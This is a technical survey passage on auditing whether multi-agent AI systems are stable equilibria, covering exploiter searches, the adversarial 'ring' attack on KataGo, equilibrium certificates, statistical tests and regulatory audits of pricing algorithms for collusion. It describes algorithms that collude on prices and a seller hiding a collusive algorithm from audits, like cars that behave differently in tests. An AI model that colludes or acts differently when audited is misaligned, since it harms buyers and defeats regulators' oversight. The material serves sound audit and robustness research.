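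In small games, an exact calculation shows how much the exploiter misses. The table gives the summed gains for Liar's Dice and for Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck. One frozen policy acts at random, and the other comes from a standard learning algorithm.

| Game | Frozen policy | Gain found | Exact gain | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | Random | 1.47 | 1.56 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | Trained | 1.53 | 1.58 | 97% |
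| Leduc poker | Random | 4.07 | 4.74 | 86% |
| Leduc poker | Trained | 4.46 | 4.78 | 93% |

The trained policies were slightly easier to exploit than random play, but an ordinary match would not have shown how exploitable they were. When the trained Leduc policy played a policy very close to equilibrium, it lost an average of 0.72 per game, about 30% of what a best response would have won. A near-equilibrium policy limits how much it can lose but isn't tailored to exploit its opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who chooses at random only breaks even on average against one who always plays rock.

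A search can find a much smaller share of the possible gain, even against a very simple opponent. In a simplified form of no-limit poker, Timbers and colleagues tested opponents whose exact exploitability they could calculate. Against one that always calls, the trained exploiter found only 1.61 of a possible 2.33 big blinds per game, while an older search method designed for poker found 2.31. Against an opponent that plays at random, the trained exploiter found 8.71 of 8.80, while the older method found only 5.69. An auditor should therefore run several different searches and report the largest gain, remeasured on fresh runs so that luck does not inflate it.

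Agents that set prices or quantities choose from a continuous range of actions, and a system may have more than two such agents. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) looks for equilibria in such games by estimating the sum of the players' deviation gains and adjusting the policies to reduce it. One of its methods trains several candidate deviations for each player and uses whichever currently performs best. Better candidates get more weight in training, but the others keep some so that an early leader doesn't leave them permanently untrained. The other method trains a network that takes a whole strategy profile as input and returns a candidate deviation for each player. An auditor could reuse such a network after each small update to the agents instead of starting every search from scratch.

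### What happened with AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues also trained their own version of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, and tried to exploit it in chess and Go. The exploiters ran for one day on 64 specialised processors for play and four for learning.

In chess, the exploiter beat a version of AlphaZero that had trained for 50,000 steps, but found nothing against versions with 100,000 steps or more. Those versions did not play perfectly, since even the finished agent could beat the chess program Stockfish only up to level 5. The researchers think the exploiter failed because it never won a game at the start and so had nothing to learn from. The same would happen with the secret 100-bit discount code described earlier, because an agent that submits wrong codes gets no hint of the right one.

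In Go, the exploiter learned to beat AlphaZero no matter how much AlphaZero searched before each move, although learning took longer against more search. The exploiter kept playing until the board was almost full. Both sides then passed, which ends the game, and AlphaZero lost on the count, though it had predicted a win until then. Human players would have removed the exploiter's dead stones and counted the game as a win for AlphaZero, but most computer Go environments don't remove dead stones before counting.

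A profitable deviation found in a simulator proves instability under the simulator's rules. Before reporting it, the auditor should check that the deployed system scores outcomes the same way and that a real agent could carry out the deviating policy.

### How long recent studies search

Researchers still use this approach to compare methods for training agents. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests its method on seven two-player zero-sum games. It calculates exploitability exactly for four of them, the largest of which has about 27 million situations that a player can tell apart. The other three, Battleship, no-limit Texas hold'em and a larger version of Liar's Dice, each have more than 10²⁰ such situations. For these, it trains an exploiter for 10,000 updates, about 4% of the roughly 250,000 used to train the policies being tested.

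Yu and colleagues call the result a lower bound whose tightness depends on how well the exploiter learned. They give the exploiter the same budget against every method, which makes the ranking fair, and the ranking broadly agrees with the results of matches between the policies. But an audit also needs the size of each policy's deviation gain. If the search finds only half of each gain, the ranking will be correct but every figure will be too low.

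*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) defines exploitability as the average deviation gain instead of the sum. This matters when there are many agents, because if the average over n agents is at most ε, a single agent could still gain up to nε. For ten agents with an average gain of 0.01, the auditor can rule out only individual gains above 0.1.

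They calculate exploitability exactly for games with 23 to 52 million distinguishable situations. For the largest games, they rely on matches instead of searching for deviations. Over a million hands of poker, their agent won an average of 0.033 big blinds per hand, with a reported uncertainty of 0.019, against a strong program called Slumbot. Each match tests only one deviation. In this case, if two copies of the new agent were playing each other and one player switched to Slumbot, that player would probably do worse.

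### Self-play and the Go programs

An operator's claim that the agents have trained long enough to reach an equilibrium is doubtful in general, because no known method finds an equilibrium efficiently in every game. The claim is better supported in two-player zero-sum games, where idealised forms of self-play (training an agent against copies of itself) provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. The best test of whether real training also converges comes from Go, where self-play has produced programs far stronger than human players.

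In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. When two copies of KataGo play each other and alternate colours, each wins half the games. If that pair were in equilibrium, no other policy could win more than half its games against KataGo. The researchers kept KataGo's weights fixed and trained an adversary against it, starting with older versions of KataGo that used little search and moving to stronger settings as the adversary improved. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

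The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a player facing KataGo who switches from KataGo to the adversary raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to more than 0.97, a deviation gain of more than 0.47. More search by KataGo reduced the gain, but the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

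The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to protect from capture. The adversary does not play well in general and loses to human amateurs, so an auditor who looked for deviations only among stronger conventional players would have missed it. After the researchers found the trick, human experts could use it to beat KataGo and other superhuman programs without a computer's help.

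KataGo's developer began to train it on positions from the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the resulting version and two defences of their own. The first, iterated adversarial training, had nine rounds. In each, the defender learned to beat the latest adversary, then a new adversary learned to beat the defender. The second replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was to blame. New adversaries beat all three. The table shows win rates for several of these adversaries and the number of positions the defender examined per move. About 64 positions per move are enough for superhuman play.

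| Defender | Adversary | Positions per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | not stated |
| After nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| After nine rounds | Last in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

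In the last row, a policy with a glaring weakness elsewhere still wins 42% of games against a defender that searches very deeply. This alone is not a profitable deviation from a pair of defenders, because each already wins half the games. An audit should test agents at the settings the operator will use, because a deviation that is profitable against one amount of search may not be profitable against another.

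In the nine-round defence, each new defender could beat all the earlier adversaries, usually in more than 95% of games with a little search. An auditor who tested the defenders only against known attacks would have passed every one. The new attacks were mostly variations on the ring, and human players find them no harder to handle than the original. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since changing the network did not help. An agent that meets only its own style of play may get stuck in a habit that its copies don't exploit. They inferred this by elimination and have not tested it directly.

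This is very strong evidence against an operator's argument from self-play, because the conditions favoured that argument. Go is a two-player, zero-sum game, the setting where convergence theory is strongest, and KataGo had an enormous amount of training. Systems with many agents and partly shared interests have less theory behind them and usually far less training.

Tseng and colleagues also propose measuring robustness by how much compute it takes to train a successful adversary. An auditor can make a failed search informative by reporting the compute used, as in "We found no gain above 0.05 using 20% of the agents' training compute." This is a modest claim that others can check. It does not rule out a method that needs less compute, or an attacker who starts from a known trick, as several of these adversaries did.

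### Certificates that bound the untried deviations

The simplest upper bounds on an agent's gain from deviating come from limits on payoffs. If a platform caps every agent's earnings at 1 and an agent already earns 0.97, no change of policy can earn it more than another 0.03. A cap on the whole interaction is usually too loose to be useful, but tighter caps may apply to parts of it.

Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, turn this idea into a general method. They treat a game as a tree that branches at every action and every chance event. An equilibrium certificate consists of two things:

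- the trunk, which is the part of the tree that someone has explored, with a lower and an upper limit on each agent's payoff wherever exploration stopped
- a policy for each agent in the explored part.

Suppose agent 1 can either accept a standing offer that pays each of two agents 0.6 or open a negotiation that may run to hundreds of messages. In the strategy profile being checked, agent 1 accepts. Nobody has explored the negotiation, but the platform's rules limit agent 1's payoff from it to 0.5, so agent 1 cannot gain by negotiating. Agent 2 has no decision to make unless the negotiation opens, so it cannot gain by deviating either, and the profile is a Nash equilibrium. If the limit were 0.65 instead, the auditor could conclude only that agent 1 would gain at most 0.05 by deviating. To tighten that bound, the auditor would have to explore the negotiation.

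In general, the checker compares the most an agent could earn by deviating if luck favoured it in every unexplored branch with the least it could be earning now. For every agent i,

βᵢ*(π₋ᵢ) − αᵢ(π) ≤ ε

Here βᵢ*(π₋ᵢ) is the agent's best-response payoff when each unexplored branch has its maximum possible value, and αᵢ(π) is the agent's payoff under the profile when each has its minimum possible value. If the inequality holds, the profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the full game, whatever policies the agents follow in the unexplored part.

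Checking is fast because the checker uses the limits in place of everything beyond the trunk, the explored part of the game tree. For each agent, it works backwards through the trunk once, choosing the best action at each decision. The time this takes grows roughly in proportion to the size of the trunk and doesn't depend on the size of the full game. This is consistent with the hardness results for agents that interact over time, because those results are about running time relative to the size of a compact description of the game, which can generate an exponentially larger tree.

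### How much of the game a certificate needs

For a profile that is already stable, Zhang and Sandholm prove that the trunk need only contain the situations that play can reach when at most one agent departs from its policy. Suppose two agents take turns making 20 yes-or-no decisions each, and both see all previous moves. The game has 2⁴⁰ possible endings, about 1.1 trillion. If both policies are deterministic, one agent's deviations can lead to only 2²⁰ endings, about a million, because the other agent's replies are fixed. To check both agents, the auditor therefore has to examine only about two million endings.

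The trunk is larger when agents choose at random, because play can then reach more of the tree. Language-model agents choose their words partly at random, so they could in principle reach almost any conversation. But the auditor can leave unlikely branches closed. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and, whatever agent i does, the other agents' policies and chance lead to a branch with probability at most 0.001. Leaving that branch closed then weakens the bound on agent i's gain by at most 0.002.

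The certificates that Zhang and Sandholm computed for benchmark games were often small. Those in the table are all for exact equilibria (ε = 0). In Goofspiel, players bid cards to win prizes.

| Game | Nodes in the full tree | Share explored | Share needed after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search game | 234,705 | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards, bids visible | 2,006,323 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards, bids hidden | 2,006,323 | 13.3% | 8.5% |
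| Goofspiel, 5 cards, random prize order | 8,530,656 | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | 3,578,472 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

The share usually fell as a game grew. For Goofspiel with hidden bids, it went from 27.5% with four cards to 13.3% with six. Hidden information and random events both increased the share. This version of Leduc poker allows unlimited raises, so its full tree is infinite, and the table counts only the part with up to 12 raises in a row. The search never needed to go past that limit, so a finite certificate was enough for the whole game.

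Some games have no small certificate. In one example, two players play many rounds of matching pennies. After each round, player 2 learns what player 1 chose, but player 1 does not learn what player 2 chose. Both have to keep randomising, so play spreads over the whole tree, and for small ε any certificate is nearly as large as the tree. With 20 rounds, the tree again has about 1.1 trillion endings. Yet it is easy to verify that tossing a fair coin in every round is an equilibrium, because neither player can change its own expected payoff by playing differently. So a profile with no small certificate may still be easy to verify by other means.

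### Which guarantees need a two-player zero-sum game

The definition of a certificate and the method for checking one hold for any number of agents with any payoffs, but the method for finding one and the measured certificate sizes are for two-player zero-sum games.

In those games, Zhang and Sandholm can compute the best certificate that the explored part of the game (the trunk) allows. They solve the trunk twice, once with every unexplored branch set to the lower limit on player 1's payoff and once with every one set to the upper limit. Each player then takes its policy from the version that is worse for it. The difference between the two solutions bounds the sum of the players' deviation gains. If this bound is too large, the method explores the branches that the players would reach if each were optimistic about the unknown payoffs, and solves the trunk again. With more players or partly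 shared interests, even solving the trunk requires finding an equilibrium, which is computationally hard.

This method chooses the policies itself, whereas an auditor has to take a deployed system's policies as given. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether there is an easy way to construct the smallest trunk that certifies a given profile. An auditor can still start with a small trunk, calculate the bound, and open whichever branches contribute most to it.

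The auditor must be able to run the system from start to finish and, for any history of actions, get the list of legal moves, the agent whose turn it is, and correct limits on the payoffs that can follow. The auditor can use sampling when the probabilities of chance events are unknown, but this adds some error to ε and works only if payoffs are bounded. Otherwise, every sample could miss a very rare event with an enormous payoff. An operator can make certification easier by building limits into the system, such as a maximum order size or a cap on what an agent can earn from any one negotiation.

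### Comparing a short list of policies

When neither a good certificate nor an exhaustive search is possible, the auditor can consider only a list of policies. Empirical game-theoretic analysis does this by treating each complete policy as a single action and estimating the payoffs by simulation, which produces a small payoff table that represents a much larger game.

Suppose five agents can each run one of four policies, such as four versions of a pricing program. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 profiles, and an auditor might have to simulate all of them to find every equilibrium in fixed policies. To check just the profile the agents are using, the auditor needs to simulate only that profile and those in which a single agent switches policy. Each of the five agents has three alternatives, so there are 1 + 5 × 3 = 16 of these. If the agents are interchangeable and all use the same policy, four profiles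 are enough.

If the agents are interchangeable, the full table is also smaller, because only the number of agents using each policy matters. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) gives the number of rows for p agents and k policies as the number of ways to choose p items from p + k − 1. For five agents and four policies, this is 56 rows instead of 1,024.

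The paper also bounds the effect of sampling error in the simulated payoffs. Suppose every estimated payoff is within ε of the true one. A deviation's true payoff may be up to ε higher than estimated, and the agent's current payoff up to ε lower, so the true gain from deviating may exceed the estimated gain by up to 2ε. An exact equilibrium of the estimated table is therefore a 2ε-Nash equilibrium of the true table. If the largest estimated gain is 0.02 and ε is 0.05, the true gain from switching to any listed policy is at most 0.12.

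To find out how many runs this takes, let M be the number of payoffs to estimate, each from n independent runs, and scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. Tuyls and colleagues show that

P(every estimate is within ε) ≥ (1 − 2e^(−2ε²n))^M

For the full table in the example, M is 1,024 × 5 = 5,120. With ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 2,450 runs of each profile, or 2.5 million in total. To check only the one profile, the auditor needs each agent's current payoff and its payoffs under three alternatives, so M is 20. This takes about 1,340 runs of each of 16 profiles, or roughly 21,000 in total. Halving ε quadruples the number of runs, while adding more policies to the list barely changes the number of runs per profile.

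The guarantee can be weak when data are scarce. Tuyls and colleagues apply the bound to recorded games between three versions of AlphaGo, the program that preceded AlphaZero. In the estimated table, both players using the strongest version is an equilibrium. The records contain between 63 and 133 games for each pair. With ε = 0.15, this gives at least 78% confidence that neither player could gain more than 0.30 in win probability by switching to one of the other two versions.

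Adding a strategy to the list can reveal a profitable deviation that no number of games among the original three would show. The complete version of AlphaGo, which was not among those three, won 95% of its games against the version in the equilibrium. Once it is on the list, a player who switches to it raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to about 0.95, so the profile that looked stable has a deviation gain of about 0.45.

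The auditor can lengthen the list systematically with policy-space response oracles, a method that trains an exploiter against the current equilibrium of the table, adds it to the list, estimates the new payoffs and repeats. According to Yu and colleagues, such methods must in the worst case go through every deterministic policy, and the number of these grows exponentially with the size of the game. In practice the auditor stops when a new exploiter gains nothing, though the search may have missed a profitable deviation. Unless payoff limits or a certificate cover the remaining policies, the verdict applies only to those on the list.

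## Statistical tests on recorded behaviour

Sometimes an auditor cannot run the agents or read their policies, and has only records of what they did. These records are enough to test whether the agents' behaviour is close to an equilibrium if the auditor knows the payoffs and the agents face the same choice many times. In markets, the payoffs depend on costs and demand that the auditor does not know and must estimate as part of the test.

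### Checking the observed frequencies

Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013), in *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application*, study the most direct test. The auditor counts how often each agent took each action, treats these frequencies as the agent's policy, and calculates the deviation gains.

Suppose two agents play matching pennies for 1,000 rounds, with a payoff of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Agent 1 showed heads 530 times and agent 2 showed heads 500 times. Agent 2 wins when the coins differ, so it could have won 53% of rounds by always showing tails, compared with an expected 50% at its recorded frequencies. The frequencies therefore form a 0.03-Nash equilibrium. But in 1,000 tosses, a fair coin lands at least as far from an even split as agent 1 did about 6% of the time, so the apparent gain may be luck. The auditor needs to know how many rounds are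 enough to distinguish a real gain from chance.

Let there be n agents with m actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1. The auditor chooses the largest deviation gain to accept, δ, a margin ε, and an acceptable probability of error, α. The profile passes if the observed frequencies form a (δ + ε/2)-Nash equilibrium. Babichenko and colleagues prove that the test is reliable when the number of rounds k satisfies

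k > (72/ε²) · ln(24n(m + 1)/(αε))

A δ-Nash equilibrium then passes with probability at least 1 − α, and a profile in which some agent could gain more than δ + ε fails with at least the same probability. If the largest gain is between δ and δ + ε, either result is acceptable. Every test needs such a margin, because a profile that barely meets the standard can be arbitrarily close to one that doesn't.

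For 100 agents with 10 actions each, a margin of 0.1 and an error probability of 0.05, the bound is about 111,500 rounds, or about 77 days if the agents act once a minute. For 10,000 agents, the bound rises only 30%, to about 144,600 rounds. Each doubling of the number of agents adds about 5,000 rounds. Changing the margin has a much larger effect. Halving it to 0.05 raises the bound for 100 agents to about 466,000 rounds.

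The bound grows so slowly because the auditor has to estimate n(m + 1) payoffs, one for each agent's current policy and one for each of its actions, and the chance of a large error in any of them shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. A few more rounds are therefore enough to estimate many more payoffs. Another reason is that errors in the other agents' action frequencies do not accumulate. If the agents choose independently, the auditor can combine agent 1's action from one round with agent 2's from another and get as good a sample of their behaviour as a real round.

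The number of recorded rounds a test needs has to grow to some extent with the number of agents, because more agents will look exploitable by chance. If 10,000 agents each toss a fair coin for ten rounds, about 20 of them will get the same side every time. Each of those 20 looks easy to exploit, even though the system is in equilibrium.

The bound covers the amount of data but not the computation. If each of 100 agents submits a 100-bit message, about 593,000 rounds are enough. To decide whether the observed frequencies form an equilibrium, the auditor still has to find the best of 2¹⁰⁰ messages, the same search that makes circuit games hard to check.

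### What the frequency test assumes

The auditor must know the payoff from every joint action, including those that never occurred. The agents' policies must also stay the same throughout the record, so the test does not suit agents that are still learning or that react to earlier rounds. One suitable case is an encounter repeated many times in separate environments, with agents that keep no memory between repetitions.

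The test also treats each round as a complete game. Suppose two sellers keep prices high by threatening a price war. Their strategies may be a Nash equilibrium of the whole interaction, but they fail the test because either seller could gain within a single round by undercutting the other.

Agents that are copies of one model may not choose independently, as the test assumes. Suppose two copies play matching pennies and always show the same side because they share a source of random numbers. Each shows heads half the time, so their frequencies match the equilibrium and the profile passes the test. Yet the agent that wins when the coins differ loses every round, and would win every round if it reversed its choices.

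The frequency test can also show a gain that does not exist. The dispatcher in the earlier example sends five of the ten agents to server A each morning, and each agent uses A half the time. If the auditor assumes the agents choose independently, an agent on A appears to share it with 4.5 others on average and to wait 5.5, compared with 6 on B. Always choosing A therefore appears to beat the current mixture by 0.25. In fact, an agent that switched to A after being sent to B would join five others and still wait 6, so it would gain nothing.

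If choices may be correlated, the auditor should keep each round's joint action intact and test for correlated equilibrium. For each agent, the auditor finds the best way to replace each action with another every time it occurs, then averages the gain over the record. Babichenko and colleagues show that it is enough to have

k > (8/ε²) · (m ln m + ln n − ln α)

For 100 agents with 10 actions each, this is about 25,000 rounds, fewer than the frequency test needs. But the number of rounds grows slightly faster than the number of actions. With 1,000 actions per agent, it is about 5.5 million, compared with 144,000 for the frequency test.

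Any test needs more rounds as the number of possible labels, m, grows. Suppose two agents play matching pennies and both attach the same label to their moves in each round. In one system, the coins are random whatever the label. In another, each label always goes with the same pair of sides, so an agent that knew the pattern could win every round. Nobody can tell the two systems apart until a label repeats. Babichenko and colleagues use this game to prove that any test needs at least √(m/2) rounds, which is about 8 × 10¹⁴ for 100-bit labels.

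### Auditing a pricing algorithm

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit for markets in which the regulator knows neither the seller's costs nor its demand. They prefer records of behaviour to source code, because a neural network's code reveals little about how it behaves. They also prefer them to trial runs, because a seller could hide collusion during a trial, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in emissions tests.

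The seller has a fixed cost per unit and chooses from a list of k prices. In each round, its algorithm assigns a probability to each price and draws one at random. The transcript that the seller gives the regulator contains, for every round,

- the probabilities that the algorithm assigned to the prices
- the price it drew and posted
- the demand at that price.

Cryptography can prove that the seller drew the price from the stated probabilities. The regulator does not need to know the rivals' prices or what information the seller had.

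The audit measures calibrated regret, which is what the seller could have gained in hindsight by consistently replacing each price with another. If pₜ is the price in round t, uₜ(p) is the profit that price p would have earned in that round, and T is the number of rounds, it is

R = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

where σ is a rule that names a replacement for each price, possibly the same price.

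For example, suppose a seller pays $1 per unit and can charge $3, $4 or $5. Over 100 days, it charged $3 on 50 quiet days and $5 on 50 busy days. The table shows its daily profit at each price, given what its rivals charged on those days.

| Days | Price charged | Profit at $3 | Profit at $4 | Profit at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 quiet | $3 | $40 | $15 | $8 |
| 50 busy | $5 | $38 | $54 | $40 |

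The best rule keeps $3 and replaces $5 with $4. This adds $14 in profit on half the days, so the calibrated regret is $7 per day. A weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's profit only with what it could have earned by charging a single price every day. The seller earned an average of $40 and could have earned at most $39 that way, so it has no regret by this measure. The seller's prices show that it can tell busy days from quiet ones, and calibrated regret is stricter because it also measures how well the seller uses that information.

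A real transcript shows demand only at the posted price, so the regulator has to estimate demand at other prices. To make this possible, the audit requires the seller to give every price some probability in every round. Suppose a seller charges $4 in a random 10% of rounds, and half the customers buy at that price. The regulator counts each of those rounds as 0.5/0.1 = 5 and every other round as 0. Over 1,000 rounds, about 100 count as 5, so the average is about 0.5, which matches the actual demand at $4.

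The regulator also needs the seller's cost, but knows only a plausible range for it. It calculates the regret for every cost in the range and uses the lowest result, giving the seller the benefit of the doubt. In the example, if the regulator accepts costs from $0.50 to $1.50, the lowest regret is $5 per day, at a cost of $1.50. If the range extends to $3, the lowest regret is about $0.33, at a cost of $2.67. A seller with such a high cost would have had good reason to charge $5 on busy days.

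Finally, the regulator adds a margin of error to the estimated regret and compares the sum with twice a target level r:

- The seller passes if the estimate plus the margin is at most 2r.
- It fails otherwise.

With enough data, the test passes a seller whose true regret is at most r and fails a seller whose regret is at least 2r for every plausible cost, each with probability at least 1 − α. The margin of error puts the burden of proof on the seller, so one that posts some prices very rarely gets a large margin and fails, even if it prices competitively.

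If p̄ is the highest price and q the smallest probability given to any price, the stated number of rounds is

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) · (kp̄/r)² · (1/q + 1)²

Suppose there are ten prices up to 1, the target is 0.05, and the regulator wants 95% confidence. If the seller gives every price a probability of at least 1%, the formula requires about 6.8 billion rounds. An existing algorithm can guarantee this minimum probability by picking a price uniformly at random in 10% of rounds, but this may increase its regret by as much as 0.1, twice the target. Picking random prices in only 1% of rounds adds at most 0.01 to the regret but raises the required number of rounds to about 665 billion.

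These figures are worst-case bounds, and a better analysis might lower them. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) present a later version of the audit in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. They acknowledge that the bound is large and recommend the method mainly for online markets with frequent transactions. Regulators already use simpler screens, which Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) review in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*. Electricity regulators look for unusually similar prices and for producers that withhold capacity together, and procurement authorities look for bidders who take turns winning. Investigators can use these patterns to decide where to look, but the patterns do not measure what any agent could gain by deviating.

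### From low regret to correlated equilibrium

If every seller has low calibrated regret, their recorded prices form an approximate correlated equilibrium. A mediator could pick a past round at random and privately recommend to each seller the price it charged then. To deviate, a seller needs a rule that names a replacement for each recommended price. This rule is the σ in the definition of regret, so the most the seller can gain is its calibrated regret. If no seller's regret exceeds ε, no seller can gain more than ε.

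Hartline and colleagues use the long-run version of this result, which Foster and Vohra proved in 1997. If every seller's calibrated regret approaches zero, the distribution of recorded prices approaches a correlated equilibrium. This is an equilibrium of the one-round game with the costs the regulator used. If a seller passed only because the regulator accepted a cost that was too high, the result does not apply to that seller's real incentives.

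In the pricing games behind the proposal by Hartline and colleagues, prices are competitive when every seller has low regret. They therefore propose vanishing calibrated regret as a definition of non-collusion, and give three economic arguments for it. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) cites this link between low regret and competitive prices as the reason for auditing regret.

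A seller can satisfy the definition alone, because known algorithms achieve vanishing calibrated regret whatever its rivals do. Sellers can also respond to the same information. For example, hotels in a business district can all charge more on weekdays, when they know demand is higher. And a seller never fails the definition by choosing its most profitable price given what its rivals charge. Courts in the United States generally require evidence of an express agreement before they find sellers liable for collusion. Algorithms can keep prices high without such an agreement, so Hartline and colleagues want a test that relies on the outcome.

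Like the frequency test, the definition applies to one round at a time, so it rejects high prices that the threat of a price war keeps stable. Here the rejection is deliberate, but it means that a configuration can fail the audit and still be stable.

An auditor testing the stability of a repeated interaction would need to measure policy regret, which compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned under another policy, including the effect of its rivals' reactions to the change. Hartline and colleagues consider algorithms that minimise policy regret problematic because they can settle on outcomes that the audit would count as collusive. Their concern makes sense for a competition regulator, but an auditor of stability has to count the rivals' reactions.

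### Prices never charged and costs not known

The 2024 audit fails any seller that completely rules out a price. This is restrictive, since a seller may prefer $2.99 to $3.00 or avoid the number 13. The 2025 version drops this rule and uses pessimistic regret, the highest regret consistent with the transcript.

It relies on the assumption that demand does not rise with price. If a seller never posts $4, the regulator assumes that demand at $4 would equal demand at the next lower price the seller might have posted in that round. Suppose the seller in the earlier example draws its busy-day price from $3 and $5, and the regulator estimates that 19 customers would buy at $3. The regulator then assumes that 19 would also buy at $4, for a profit of $57. The true figures are 18 customers and $54, so the regulator slightly overestimates the seller's regret. If the seller could have posted only $5,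 the regulator would have to assume that every potential customer would buy at $4.

The seller may still be pricing well, but the records cannot prove it. Hartline and colleagues show that any audit that reliably catches high regret must make assumptions at least as unfavourable to the seller as these. They also show how to estimate the price probabilities from the posted prices when the seller has not recorded the probabilities. This method works if the probabilities change slowly, but the researchers leave open how to test that condition from data.

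The larger problem is the seller's cost. Hartline and colleagues simulated two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Both used Q-learning, a method that repeatedly updates an estimate of each price's long-run earnings. They could choose among 19 prices from 0.05 to 0.95, and each of the 100 simulations lasted a million rounds. In most cases the sellers settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the 0.50 and 0.55 of the most profitable equilibrium of the one-round game.

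Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1 and about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the regulator knew its cost was close to 0.1, but pass if the regulator considered 0.3 plausible. Better demand data would not solve this, because the same pattern appeared when the researchers calculated regret from the true demand. For a seller with a cost of 0.25, a price of 0.60 is the best response to 0.65.

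In these simulations, the algorithm had the seller's true cost and still arrived at prices that would suit a seller with a higher cost. Hartline and colleagues recommend that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in the market, and suggest requiring third-party pricing software to record the cost each seller enters.

These comparisons use the estimated regret without the margin of error. The algorithms explored at random in 1% of rounds, so each of the 19 prices had at least about a 0.05% chance of being chosen. By the paper's formula, the margin at 95% confidence would be about 150 after a million rounds, although a seller's profit per round cannot exceed 1. The full test would therefore have failed every seller in the simulations, whatever its cost, as well as competitive sellers that explored in the same way. The simulations show a weakness in what the audit measures, but the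 audit would need far more data to give a useful result in this setting.

### Objections to the regret definition

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) examines the case where only one seller has low regret. The first seller deploys a learning algorithm with low calibrated regret, and the second then chooses the pricing policy that earns it the most against that algorithm. The second seller's policy can be a fixed set of probabilities over prices, which cannot contain a threat because it ignores the first seller's prices. Even then, prices end up well above the competitive level, and both sellers profit.

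A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose buyers pay at most 1, costs are zero, and everyone buys from the cheaper seller. The second seller charges 1 with probability 52% and 0.50 with probability 48%. The first seller's algorithm learns that it sells 52% of the time at 0.99, earning about 0.51 per round, and always sells at 0.49, earning only 0.49, so it charges 0.99. The second seller earns 0.24 per round from its sales at 0.50, and buyers pay about 0.75 on average. If the sellers undercut each other instead, the price would fall almost to zero.

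Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that such a pair of algorithms can form a Nash equilibrium when each seller's choice of algorithm counts as its action. High prices can therefore be stable even when neither seller makes threats and both pursue their own profit. This challenges the common view among economists that high prices require either threats or a seller that fails to pursue its own profit.

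Hartline and colleagues reply that the second seller would fail their audit. In the simplified example, the first seller always charges 0.99, so the second could have charged 0.98 every time and earned 0.98 instead of 0.24. Its calibrated regret is therefore 0.74. Two sellers cannot both have vanishing calibrated regret while keeping prices above the competitive level. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues agree that both sellers must meet the condition.

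The reply is correct if the regulator audits every seller. It is much weaker if some sellers set prices by hand or operate outside the regulator's reach, because the audited seller passes while buyers still pay high prices. The second seller's regret also overstates what it could gain. If it charged 0.98 every time, the first seller's algorithm would learn to undercut it, and the extra profit would soon disappear. The audit would penalise the second seller for a pricing strategy that serves its long-run interests. That may be good competition policy, but it makes the audit a poor guide to whether the configuration is stable.

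Another objection is that honest sellers can fail the audit because their algorithms perform badly. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) considers this an advantage, because the definition lets a regulator identify sellers whose algorithms make statistical mistakes or have learned collusive strategies such as tit-for-tat. Hartline and colleagues argue that good algorithms are widely available, so a seller seeking profit has no reason to use one that fails to optimise. Even so, a failed audit is not evidence that the seller intended to collude or that its rivals were involved.

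A regulator might try to reduce the burden by requiring only low best-in-hindsight regret, but this weaker test can pass sellers who charge more than the equilibrium price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices become competitive if two sellers both use a common type of algorithm that favours whichever prices would have earned the most so far, at least when the cheaper seller gets all the customers. But Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which one seller can manipulate such an algorithm. Both sellers then charge more than the equilibrium price in a substantial share of rounds and earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, even though both have vanishing best-in-hindsight regret.

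### Events that never occurred

A transcript records one run of an algorithm, and the algorithm may behave differently in another. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a seller that secretly tosses a coin before the first round to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive one, the transcript looks the same as an honest seller's, however long it is. They prove that no method can reliably estimate the whole algorithm's regret from such data, and accept that their audit covers only the recorded run.

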